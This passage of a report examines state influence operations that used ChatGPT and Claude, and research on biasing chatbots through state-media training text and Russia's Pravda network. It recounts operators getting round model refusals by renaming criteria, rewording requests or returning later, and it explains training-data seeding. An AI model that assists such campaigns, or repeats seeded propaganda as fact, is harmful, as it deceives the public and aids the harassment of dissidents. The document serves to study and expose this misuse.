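Claude also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". When Claude pointed out that the staff scores rewarded political loyalty, the operator renamed the criteria in neutral terms and continued. The operator also wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

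This is the best-supported attribution among the Russian cases. Anthropic began investigating after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, and assessed that the operator was Politology's local media coordinator. All Eyes on Wagner's reporting independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. The project's investigation, which Lautman summarises, also found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions in the name of Politology's coordinator in the country.

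### The 2026 midterm elections

Before the US midterms of 3 November 2026, Russia began new online operations, some of which used AI-generated disinformation, according to a September New York Times report cited in NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026). NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes false claims about Democratic candidates, AI-altered videos of celebrities and posts that impersonated real news organisations.

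Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes blamed Russia for a deepfake video campaign against congressional candidates. Both sit on intelligence committees and have access to classified briefings, but they are also Democrats, and the videos attacked their party. The attribution also rests on intelligence assessments cited by the New York Times and on outside researchers cited by the Times and NPR.

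The midterm campaign is better evidence of Russia's continued interest in AI than of what language models contribute. Altering a celebrity's face or voice takes different software. A language model could easily have written the scripts, but the public accusations are about the videos.

### Volume and credibility

In most of these operations, people were already running the organisation and used the model for editing, translation or clerical work. Much of the central material came from sources other than the model. The Burke Institute copied academic papers, the Social Research Center employed researchers, Sputnik's writers started from newswires and Telegram posts, and even the CopyCop sites started from other people's articles.

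Little of this is flooding in the strict sense of crowding out other information. The 2,646 French articles amount to about seven a day across 84 websites. Icard and colleagues could collect only what was still online, so the real number was higher. It would have to be far higher to crowd out the French press. The propaganda office in Zhanggong reported more than ten times as many posts in a year, though its posts were much shorter and people wrote them. The Pravda network, whose sites republish Russian state media in bulk, comes closer to flooding.

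The operators put much of their effort into making sources look credible. An article that a real newspaper accepts could have the same reach as any other article in the paper, so in the earlier attention example it would be worth 100 posts from fake accounts. A language model can write the 100 posts at almost no cost, but it can also write the one article and polish its invented author's biography. No Bell used a model this way, and it did much better with newspaper editors than on Facebook. CopyCop sought both volume and credibility, producing articles in bulk and putting them under the names of newspapers that readers already trusted.

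OpenAI's records may understate how often operations use models to write propaganda rather than just for clerical work. OpenAI can tell that its own models did not write the Burke Institute's reports, but not whether another company's model did. If an operator wrote propaganda with a private model and used ChatGPT only to write reports for a boss, OpenAI would see only the reports. The Chinese user who planned the campaign against Japan's prime minister seems to have worked in roughly this way. In CopyCop, the main Russian case that researchers have studied through published articles rather than a provider's records, a model appears to have written most of the text.

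## How have China, Iran and other states used language models?

The user who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister also had it polish status reports on what Chinese law enforcement calls "cyber special operations", which are covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad. The case provides the most detailed published account of how a Chinese operation is organised, but much of the detail comes only from this user.

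### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister later that month, criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. According to OpenAI, the user then asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit her, with six parts:

1. Post negative comments about her and amplify them.
2. Attack her position on immigration, partly through emails to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents.
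3. Complain about the cost of living, using fake accounts and recruiting real Japanese internet users.
4. Accuse her of far-right leanings.
5. Stir up anger about American tariffs, to draw attention away from relations with China.
6. Spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused. At the end of October, the user came back with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which the refusal had delayed by two weeks at most. The report covered the first five parts and left out Inner Mongolia, the part most like the cheerleading that officials in Zhanggong used to write. According to the report, the operation had also asked Japanese influencers for help.

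The status report listed the campaign's hashtags, which investigators could check. One of them, which translates as "right-wing symbiont", is so strange that few people would have invented it independently. OpenAI found it on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv from late October, next to memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right friends and the harm American tariffs were doing to Japanese farmers. In November a more idiomatic version of the hashtag appeared, and one YouTube channel posted versions of the same video under both. Apparently nobody with good Japanese had checked the first version, even though the operation supposedly had access to language models.

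Very few people saw any of this, and the platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, by the user's count. None of the material seems to have come from OpenAI's models. Pixiv listed four of the five cartoons on one account as AI-generated, so the operators probably used another company's image software.

### What the user claimed and what investigators could match

One of the status reports claimed that 300 operators worked in the user's province alone, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The user listed more than 100 tactics and claimed activity on over 300 foreign platforms. OpenAI searched for public traces of this activity, with mixed results.

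| The user's claim | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| The campaign against Takaichi went ahead | The hashtag and matching memes on several platforms |
| Operators built a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", a website exposing personal details of over 20 dissidents | A site with that phrase in its logo, already linked to Spamouflage in 2024 |
| They spread a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with a fake obituary and gravestone | Voice of America had reported such a campaign in 2023, and an X account posted an obituary that August |
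| They got the X account of another critic, Hui Bo, restricted by filing thousands of false complaints | X had restricted the account, but nobody outside X can tell why |
| They created fake Bluesky accounts in dissidents' names | Five accounts impersonating Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024 |
| Teams tested Chinese AI models on their own machines | No confirmation |
| 300 operators worked in one province | No confirmation |

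The hashtag is the most convincing match, because it was rare and the user named it while the campaign was still starting. The false obituary is weaker evidence, since anyone who followed the news could have known about it by 2025. A match also does not show that the user's colleagues were responsible. An official could claim credit for somebody else's harassment, just as Russian operators claimed credit for hoaxes they may not have carried out.

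The staffing figures may well be exaggerated, because they come from documents written for superiors. But the user also reported setbacks. In one case, operators forged documents from an American county court to persuade a platform to take something down, and a security official admitted that they had not completed the attempt. The general picture also fits older evidence. In 2023 the US Justice Department accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to harass critics abroad and of breaking into their livestreams.

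The evidence about AI is more limited. In one monthly report, the user said teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both Chinese open-weight language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. Other reports mentioned using AI for monitoring, translation, profiling and writing. Whatever the language models now contribute, the organisation was running before either of them existed. By 2023, its operators had already spread the false obituary and a sexual smear against the exiled activist Wang Dan.

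### Two Chinese teams writing for foreigners

The two groups in OpenAI's June 2026 report show routine production more clearly. The group behind the data-centre posts was probably the social media team of a contractor for provincial governments. It took news from a regional American newspaper about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power stations to be available in future, and had ChatGPT turn it into comic strips and complaints written as if by ordinary households. The operators were not very good at passing for angry householders. Their hashtags included #capacityauction and #datacentersuccess, even though the posts complained about data centres.

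The team had thought harder about distribution. It used ChatGPT to edit a work report that set out a plan for Facebook: each account would have a believable daily life, post about lifestyle and current affairs first, and combine ordinary posts with paid advertising, and the team would keep backup accounts in case Facebook noticed. The team also asked for code to log in to several platforms automatically. This is consistent with accounts taking more resources than text in a foreign campaign.

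The same team also wrote for Chinese people living abroad. Its members posed as immigrant workers, students and mothers in the United States and drafted messages to a YouTuber, hoping to get a former Chinese police officer who lived there to talk about America's "dark side". OpenAI thought this tactic was new. Its appeal is that the team could use invented people to get genuine criticism from a former officer.

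The second group wrote about tariffs, rare earths and technology, and asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never Xi Jinping. One member called its accounts a "water army", the usual Chinese term for coordinated commenters. The group also asked for risk assessments of protests, school bullying and crowd movements in Shanghai, and for ideas for a system to monitor "key persons" online. "Key persons" is a police term, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the group belonged to. The X accounts that posted the group's material also seem to belong to a network that targeted OpenAI itself, falsely claiming that hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

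Both groups used an American model to criticise American technology policy, even though the February case had pointed to the use of Chinese models on local machines. OpenAI does not know why. The contractor may have wanted better English. Two groups caught using ChatGPT are weak evidence of what Chinese operators normally use.

### GoLaxy's plans

In August 2025, Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University made public 399 pages of leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with roots in the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents describe a far more ambitious system, which collects people's social media posts, builds psychological profiles from them, and uses the Chinese model DeepSeek to write messages for each target in the voice of a believable invented person. GoLaxy had also compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000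 other prominent Americans.

The profiles are good evidence that GoLaxy collected data on Americans, but not that it sent any of those people a tailored message. The published accounts of the leak describe no campaign aimed at them. The documents refer to work on Hong Kong in 2020 and on Taiwan's January 2024 election. The Hong Kong work, if it happened as described, came more than two years before ChatGPT and could not have used DeepSeek. GoLaxy has denied building a bot network or doing any work on elections.

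Companies that sell to governments also have reason to promise more than they can build, as the FSB's contractor did. Investigators have not yet found a Chinese operation that works the way GoLaxy's documents describe. The contractor behind the data-centre posts was a similar business, and it produced only generic comments.

### Dissidents abroad

Li Ying, known online as "Teacher Li", appears in three separate investigations. He runs an X account that publishes protest footage and censored news from inside China. The "cyber special operations" user described efforts to harass him. The data-centre team asked ChatGPT for insults to post at him, but it refused to produce personal attacks. Anthropic found that the municipal cyber police unit that used Claude for domestic surveillance was also tracking his account.

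Li matters to a Chinese police department because his readers include people in China with a VPN. He is an exile who collects news from inside the country and sends it back to them, even though the authorities blocked X long ago. To the authorities, harassing him extends domestic censorship to a foreign platform. Chinese networks seem to be the priority, since the user's own totals were millions of posts there and tens of thousands on foreign networks.

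Some of the methods are indirect censorship. China can't make X hide an account, but according to the user, its operators tried to get X to do so. They posted abuse at Hui Bo, provoked him into answering, and then reported his answers for breaking the rules. They also claimed to have created dozens of accounts with his name and picture. When OpenAI searched X for him, the top results included many fakes but not the real account. Flooding takes little effort here because there is only one real account to bury, and it can be done with a copied photograph and no language model.

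Control at home also lets these operations threaten people abroad through relatives, which a foreign state could not normally do because it depends on police who can reach those relatives. In a case that Anthropic attributes, with low confidence, to a contractor for Chinese state security, an operator used Claude to find people in Syria who could report on ethnic Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. The operator extracted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, had Claude pick out people who were short of money, disillusioned or separated from their families, and noted which of them still had relatives in Xinjiang.

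The operator in this case knew no Arabic, so Claude wrote the approaches in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in, and played an Arabic-speaking "expert" who checked whether the deception sounded right. Without the model, the operator would have needed an interpreter who could be trusted with a secret, and such interpreters are much harder to find than people who can write comments. Claude declined to help with covert interrogation or to create fake personas on a large scale.

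A local state security bureau used Claude to write daily briefings on exiles. It asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. This is the case most closely linked to physical risk, but Anthropic does not report what the bureau did with the information.

### Iran's propaganda institutions

Iran has used chatbots for propaganda since at least 2024. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes users in Iran who generated English and Spanish articles for five websites and comments for more than a dozen invented people on X. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) covers five more accounts that generated tweets and articles, which appeared on profiles and sites belonging to two known Iranian operations. These efforts were small, and the operators ran the websites themselves.

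The three accounts that Anthropic reported in September 2026 belonged to people inside the state's official propaganda bodies:

- The Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of the culture ministry, sends cultural attachés abroad.
- The Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi province ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad.
- The Bina Cultural Observatory belongs to another state body, the Islamic Propaganda Organization. Anthropic traced its account to an official at director level.

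Attribution was unusually easy because the users repeatedly told Claude where they were, what their job was and who employed them, even though they used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide. They also described their work in the language of *jihad al-tabyin*, or "explanatory jihad", a state doctrine that treats propaganda as a religious duty.

Many of their requests were for help with planning. Claude helped produce operating manuals, systems of invented personas, schedules for amplifying posts, and a nine-part portfolio of influence projects for the culture ministry. It also helped plan the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader. The user at the culture organisation wrote that attachés should be "not the narrator, but the director" of Iran's messages, so that foreign voices would appear to deliver them independently. The three bodies worked in six languages and planned to expand to 20.

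The Mashhad operation also ran a "content factory" called Manjanegh ("catapult"), with dozens of activists in several provinces. They republished material from the security services under personas with no visible connection to the services, then paid to promote it on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Anthropic saw channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, distributing the output to Persian speakers on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging app.

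The plans covered much of the world, but the clearest evidence of distribution is inside Iran, where censorship makes each planted item more influential. The activity also included attacks on the Bahá'ís, a persecuted religious minority with little chance to respond on Iranian platforms.

### Seven invented journalists

Another group in Iran did reach foreign readers, by getting real publications to carry its work. The operation, which OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines", invented seven journalists who were supposedly from the United States and other Western countries. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that almost 100 of their articles appeared in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", was presented as an American freelance writer. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) recounts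 that a small Florida newspaper published a column under his name warning Americans about the consequences of war with Iran. Instagram's information page for the Hoskins account listed it as based in Iran.

The outlets differed a good deal in how much they checked. According to NBC News figures that Huo cites, Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. But Hoskins's posts on Daily Kos, an American progressive site, appeared in a community section where anyone can publish without review, so getting them published shows little skill.

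A hundred articles in 15 months is fewer than two a week, which one hard-working freelancer could manage without a language model. The operators used ChatGPT to edit the articles and pitch them to editors, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026). Darren Linvill of Clemson University told Huo that the model gave them English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to print, which an Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years ago. This is plausible, but Iran has many fluent English writers, and the operation could presumably have hired one.

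It is uncertain whether this was a state operation. Huo reports that OpenAI thought the activity looked like a commercial firm running a campaign for a client, but could not identify the firm. The messages suited the Iranian government, and a government body is the most obvious client, but the published evidence does not show that one was involved.

### Propaganda during the 2026 war

Articles by the invented journalists became more frequent after the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. The operators also generated social media comments in Persian and English. Their message was that Iran was the victim and was standing up to American aggression, and that Israel could not be trusted as an ally, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026).

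The Bina Observatory's wartime campaign relied on other institutions' authority. The official behind it had Claude write in the voice of a Revolutionary Guards spokesperson, and the campaign attributed false claims to the American research institutions Brookings, RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. An Iranian reader who distrusts state television might give more weight to a damaging admission from an American institution, and would have no easy way to check it without access to foreign websites.

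During the 86-day shutdown that spring, anyone using ChatGPT or Claude from Iran needed a connection that nearly everyone else there had lost. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published dates precise enough to show whether the operators were working during the shutdown. If they were, Iran came close to the situation the asymmetry argument describes, in which a state's propagandists can write for foreigners while its people cannot read foreign news.

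Others besides the Iranian government also ran covert campaigns aimed at Iranians. These included PRISONBREAK, which used AI-generated videos, and the network aligned with the exile group MEK. Anthropic also banned the account of someone working for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The user was building a system to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location and political leaning, probably for Arabic-speaking customers. The user also had Claude write posts for invented people, some loyal to the Iranian government and some opposed to it. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and does not think anyone had used the fake accounts.

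### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE rarely features in Western warnings about authoritarian propaganda. It is a close American partner, and Anthropic offers its service there, unlike in China, Russia and Iran. It is also a monarchy without competitive national elections, and the operation Anthropic linked to its officials was as deceptive as any of the Chinese or Iranian ones.

The single operator gave Claude a persona called "Deadshot" and a doctrine file that set the goal of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The UAE bans the Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and the file named senior Emirati officials as the readers of the finished work. The operation included a conventional network of fake influencers, whose accounts posted near-identical graphics about Sudanese Islamists on 4 June 2026.

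The rest was aimed at a few hundred people at most. UN experts and others accuse the UAE of arming one side in Sudan's civil war, which it denies. The operator compiled files on UN investigators who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan, and profiled 18 members of the European Parliament as well as prominent journalists. A front organisation copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation and issued human-rights reports that the state had written. The operator also used the name of a real Sudanese human-rights group and wrote testimony for two people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech should mention the UAE.

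Anthropic's overview says the testimony was delivered in a live session of the council, but its case study says the company cannot confirm whether the testimony reached its audience. The case study is probably more reliable because it is more specific and more cautious.

A campaign like this depends on documents that look right to diplomats, who read a great many, and on the assumption that a Sudanese witness speaks for Sudanese people. It gains little from volume. Open institutions are vulnerable to it even without social media, because a body that hears testimony from independent groups has to admit groups it knows little about.

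### Firms that sell influence

Some operations have no visible link to a state. LKM Company, the French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites, registered the sites' web addresses within ten weeks in mid-2025 and supported them with more than 250 commenting accounts on X. It published mainly for readers in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

The best clue to who hired the network is its 318 articles about Congo, which generally supported the Congolese government on mineral deals and its conflict with Rwanda. Most of the network's early followers on X were also fake accounts with ties to Congo. Anthropic concluded that one or more customers may have had a stake in the conflict, but found no evidence that any government directed the work. A mining company or a political ally of the president would also have had reason to pay for such articles.

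The Istanbul company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri advertised its Malaysian election platform as "military-grade". It combined census and electoral data to find arguments about race, religion and royalty that would work in each of Malaysia's 222 constituencies. It also invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. When Claude objected that one document looked like material for political defamation, the user negotiated milder wording and continued.

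One request was for a million artificial views on the account of Malaysia's sitting prime minister. This doesn't show that he or his government had ordered them. The company was pursuing a contract with the national communications regulator, apparently without success, and might have wanted the views to impress the regulator. Its fake news site also ran stories from Russian and Chinese state media with the source removed. The company could have run them under a deal with either country, or because they were free and made the site look active.

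Hired firms make state operations harder to count. A government can deny a contractor's work, so some state operations will look private. Other campaigns will look like state operations because their message happens to suit a government. These firms work from France and Turkey and sell to whoever pays, so an elected politician can buy the same service as an autocrat. That matters more for the asymmetry argument than the difficulty of counting.

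### How the countries differ

| | Main aims | Who did the work | Models involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Weaken support for Ukraine, gain influence in Africa | State media staff, political operatives, covert websites | ChatGPT, Claude, probably Llama on private machines |
| China | Silence critics, discredit rival governments | Police and security units, private contractors | ChatGPT, Claude, reportedly DeepSeek and Qwen on private machines |
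| Iran | Defend the state at home, win sympathy abroad | Propaganda institutions, an unidentified commercial group | ChatGPT, Claude |
| UAE | Discredit the Muslim Brotherhood and critics of its role in Sudan | One operator linked to officials | Claude |

China stands out for harassment. An operation meant to exhaust one dissident can succeed without readers if the target stops posting. Several of the status reports claimed that targets had stopped, though Li Ying and Hui Bo were still active at the end of November 2025. Persuasion matters more in Bogus Bylines and the Emirati testimony, which both presented an argument to a chosen audience through someone that audience might trust.

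Distraction was the main purpose of the Zhanggong posts, but it plays a smaller part abroad. Changing the subject works best for someone who already controls most of the conversation. Still, the Takaichi plan included complaints about American tariffs as a distraction, and the Chinese list of tactics included burying hostile conversations under irrelevant posts.

Much of the work was meant for superiors and clients. Chinese operators polished their status reports, Iranian officials drafted ministerial portfolios, and the Emirati operator prepared briefs for senior officials. The Istanbul company built dashboards that counted the likes and views its own fake accounts had produced. Language models are very good at making such documents look professional, and the person who commissions a covert campaign often has nothing else to judge it by. The models may therefore help propagandists mislead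 their employers as much as the public.

The choice of models is harder to compare, because most of the evidence comes from the two American companies that publish these investigations. The evidence does show that many operators accept the risk of being watched. Iranian officials used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, although they could have run an open-weight model privately. Chinese operators used ChatGPT for some of their most sensitive paperwork, even though capable Chinese models were available.

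## Can a state change what chatbots say?

The operations described so far used chatbots as writing tools, and the operators still had to find readers for the text. A state that could change a chatbot's answers would reach people who ask a question and take the reply for neutral information. It could try to do this by getting its text into a model's training data, by publishing pages that a chatbot finds when it searches the web, or by controlling the company that makes the model.

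A state can try to change what chatbots say through their training text, the web pages they search, or power over their developers. Training text is a slow route because developers gather it months before a model comes out, and any one document is a tiny part of it. A chatbot with web search can quote a page within hours of its publication. A government with power over the developer doesn't need to publish anything to influence the chatbot.

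### State media in the training text

The best evidence on training text comes from *State media control influences large language models*, which *Nature* published in May 2026. Waight, Yang, Roberts and colleagues report six linked studies, mostly about China. Roberts and Yang also did the earlier work on Chinese censorship mentioned above.

The researchers began with two collections of text that the Chinese state had coordinated. One held 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and the other 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They compared both with the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open training set made from a public archive of web pages. They counted a page as a match when it shared so many five-word sequences with a state article that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied a third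 text.

About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese pages (1.64%) matched. Among pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions, about 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording reached the training set through other websites.

The paper also found 41 matches for every page from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is a little unfair, because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to one, which is still large.

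Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training text secret, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state text, gave each model the first ten words, and compared its completion with the original. The models reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the endings nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models had been trained on state text, but not that this training had changed their answers.

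The third study provides the only direct evidence that state text causes a slant, because it alone changed what a model learned. The researchers took Llama 2, which had seen very little Chinese, and trained copies of it further on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, and ordinary web pages. GPT-4o then judged whether each new version or the original gave the answer more favourable to China's government. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new version gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the training had made no difference. The other state-controlled news had a smaller effect, and ordinary web pages had the smallest.

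Training on 64,000 scripted articles could reverse a model's answers. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the trained version answered that China was a democracy.

However, models tend to give more weight to what they learned last, and this experiment put the state text near the end of training. A commercial developer would mix it in with everything else. The experiment therefore shows that state text can bias a model, but not how much it has biased ChatGPT or Claude.

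### The same question in two languages

If commercial models had learned a slant from Chinese state text, it should show most when people write to them in Chinese. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared each pair of answers, translated into one language to hide which was which. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable 75.3% of the time when the subject was China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, when it was not. A language model used as the judge picked that answer more often for bigger models, 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o.

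The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the questions mentioned Xi or the Communist Party.

In these two studies, the researchers changed only the language of the question, so language must have caused the difference. Why it did is less certain. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, even without state propaganda. The third study makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because scripted news changed the model's answers more than ordinary Chinese pages did.

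The sixth study is correlational. It covers 37 countries, such as Turkmenistan and Norway, that each contain at least 70% of the world's speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the government when asked in the country's main language than when asked in English. Countries with unfree media differ from others in many ways, but the pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages. That rules out the possibility that some languages produce more favourable answers about every government.

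Because the models in the paper are old, Waight and colleagues repeated the main tests on newer ones for a companion website, and the main results held. Every current model they tested still answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The newer models also completed state phrases far more often than the old ones. This doesn't necessarily mean they were trained on more state text, since larger models memorise more of their training data.

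Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional. China's propaganda officials wrote the articles for Chinese readers, and foreign developers collected them along with other text from the web. But a government that reads the paper could start doing it on purpose. It would have an advantage over independent newspapers because state outlets usually give their articles away. Many newspapers in democracies charge for access, for good commercial reasons, and The New York Times is suing to keep AI companies from using its work.

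The effect is poorly suited to influencing American or German voters, because it is strongest for people who ask in the language of the country doing the censoring. Most people in mainland China use domestic chatbots, whose developers are subject to separate rules, so the effect mainly reaches Chinese speakers abroad and people with a VPN. Taiwan may be the most exposed democracy, since the slant in the Llama experiment carried over strongly into the traditional Chinese characters used there.

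Developers can also leave state propaganda out of a model's training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, describes doing this with Russian propaganda. It explains that Russian law suppresses competing accounts of some subjects, so Russian web pages on those subjects mostly carry the state's view, even when state outlets didn't write them.

### The Pravda network

The Chinese articles ended up in training sets more or less by accident, but several research groups suspect that a Russian operation, the Pravda network, is deliberately trying to get its articles included. The network consists of nearly 300 active websites that pose as news outlets and republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, counted 6.3 million in 2025, or more than 17,000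 a day.

The suspected tactic is *training-data seeding*, often called "LLM grooming", which means publishing material in bulk so that language models learn or retrieve it. Researchers inferred this purpose largely because the network seemed to be producing text for machines rather than human readers. The inference is reasonable, but a cheap automated translation service would also be likely to publish a lot if its owner reported the totals to a sponsor.

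In 2024, according to Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024), NewsGuard entered 57 prompts into ten chatbots and found that they repeated Russian disinformation 32% of the time. The prompts were about stories by John Mark Dougan, the former Florida deputy later linked to CopyCop, and the chatbots often cited his fake local news sites as reliable. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested chatbots on claims from the Pravda network and reported that they repeated the claims 33% of the time.

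For NewsGuard's *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) tested the free version of Claude on ten pro-Kremlin falsehoods in April 2026. They asked about each falsehood as a neutral user, as a user who assumed it was true, and as a propagandist who wanted help spreading it. Claude repeated the falsehood in three of the 20 answers to the first two kinds of user (15%), citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. In seven earlier audits, it had cited such media in 4% of answers to similar prompts.

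According to one of the falsehoods, the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that 20,000 wounded Ukrainian soldiers had deserted and were staying illegally in France. The story came from a video with a forged *Le Point* logo. Claude cited the Pravda network's French site instead of checking the magazine's own.

The increase from 4% to 15% rests on only three bad answers. If Claude's true rate were still 4%, it would give three or more bad answers out of 20 about one time in 23. The claims were also new, so some may have been harder. The change is suggestive, but confirming it would take a bigger sample. Claude did slightly worse on ten claims that favoured Iran, repeating them in four of 20 answers to ordinary users.

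### Grooming or data voids?

A *data void* is a question that few reliable pages address, so a search engine or chatbot falls back on poor ones. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue that data voids explain the Russian citations better than grooming does.

The researchers wrote 13 prompts: five from NewsGuard's report, three about well-known falsehoods that major media had already debunked, and five about obscure claims found only on Pravda sites. Each of four chatbots answered every prompt eight times, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported the falsehood. Thirty-four, or 8%, cited a Pravda site, and most of those treated the claim as unverified or linked it to disinformation.

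All 34 citations appeared in answers to NewsGuard's prompts or the obscure ones, and none in answers about the three well-known falsehoods. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations for every kind of prompt, whereas a data void would produce them only where better sources were missing.

That is a convincing account of when chatbots cite these sites, but a weaker argument against deliberate seeding, because a seeding campaign can fill data voids. A network that publishes 17,000 articles a day doesn't need to look for gaps, since it will have something on nearly every obscure story that Russian media have run. As in the earlier attention example, planted items count for little against 1,000 honest ones but crowd out five. Riddle, a website on Russian affairs, also argues that the study does not contradict the trend NewsGuard identified.

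The study also provides little evidence about training data. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Microsoft's Copilot, which suggests that they depended on how Copilot searched the web. Researchers would have to turn off web search to find out whether a model had learned Pravda's claims in training.

Other work suggests that data voids matter but are not the only cause of false answers. Morgan Wack, who led the DC Weekly study, found in a working paper that chatbots are less accurate where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. But Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, got false answers from several models both before and after it published fact checks of the claims. Publishing reliable information helps only if the chatbot finds it and relies on it.

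### Why the audits disagree

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), from the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with 300 queries about the war in Ukraine, covering five subjects in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited a source that ISD attributed to the Russian state, but only two links led to the Pravda network. The rest included openly Russian outlets such as RT and Sputnik. The share of answers with such citations varied with the wording of the query, from 11% for neutral questions to 18% for slanted ones and 24% for demands for evidence to support a fixed opinion.

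Language made little difference in ISD's test, but it mattered in the Nature study. It also mattered when Policy Genome, a research project, asked Western, Russian and Chinese models seven questions about the war, as Euronews (2026) reported. The choice of languages may explain some of the difference, because ISD used English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, and none of these is the main language of a country that Russia or China controls.

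NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a broader test, run with NewsGuard. NPR put 30 questions about 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots, which debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. To count as debunking, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse it correctly and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI's answer about the *Le Point* story failed because it didn't express doubt until the sixth paragraph.

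At the other extreme, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated Kremlin-aligned claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%. GDI based its questions on subjects that Russian sites cover and mainstream media do not. It also counted a claim as repeated even when the chatbot named the source and warned the reader about it.

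One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude replied that the Russian defence ministry said it had, that every report it had found came from Russian state media, and that it could not find independent confirmation. This careful answer still counts as repeating the claim. Mistral gave eight differently worded answers to the same question. In some it presented the capture as a fact, and in at least one it found no evidence for it.

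GDI's more useful figure is how often a model presented a claim as true. Mistral did this in 48% of the answers that repeated a claim, and Claude in 28%. That is roughly 34% of Mistral's 128 answers and 20% of Claude's 128, far below 70% but still bad.

| Test | Questions | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Pravda network claims, ten chatbots | Repeating the claim | 33% |
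| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, some on well-known claims | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 300 queries on the war in Ukraine | Citing a Russian state source, for any purpose | 18% |
| Marchl and colleagues | Ten pro-Kremlin claims, ordinary users, Claude only | Repeating the claim | 15% |
| NPR | 15 claims from three countries, six chatbots | Failing to debunk clearly | About 25% |
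| GDI | Subjects chosen as data voids, two models | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70–71% |

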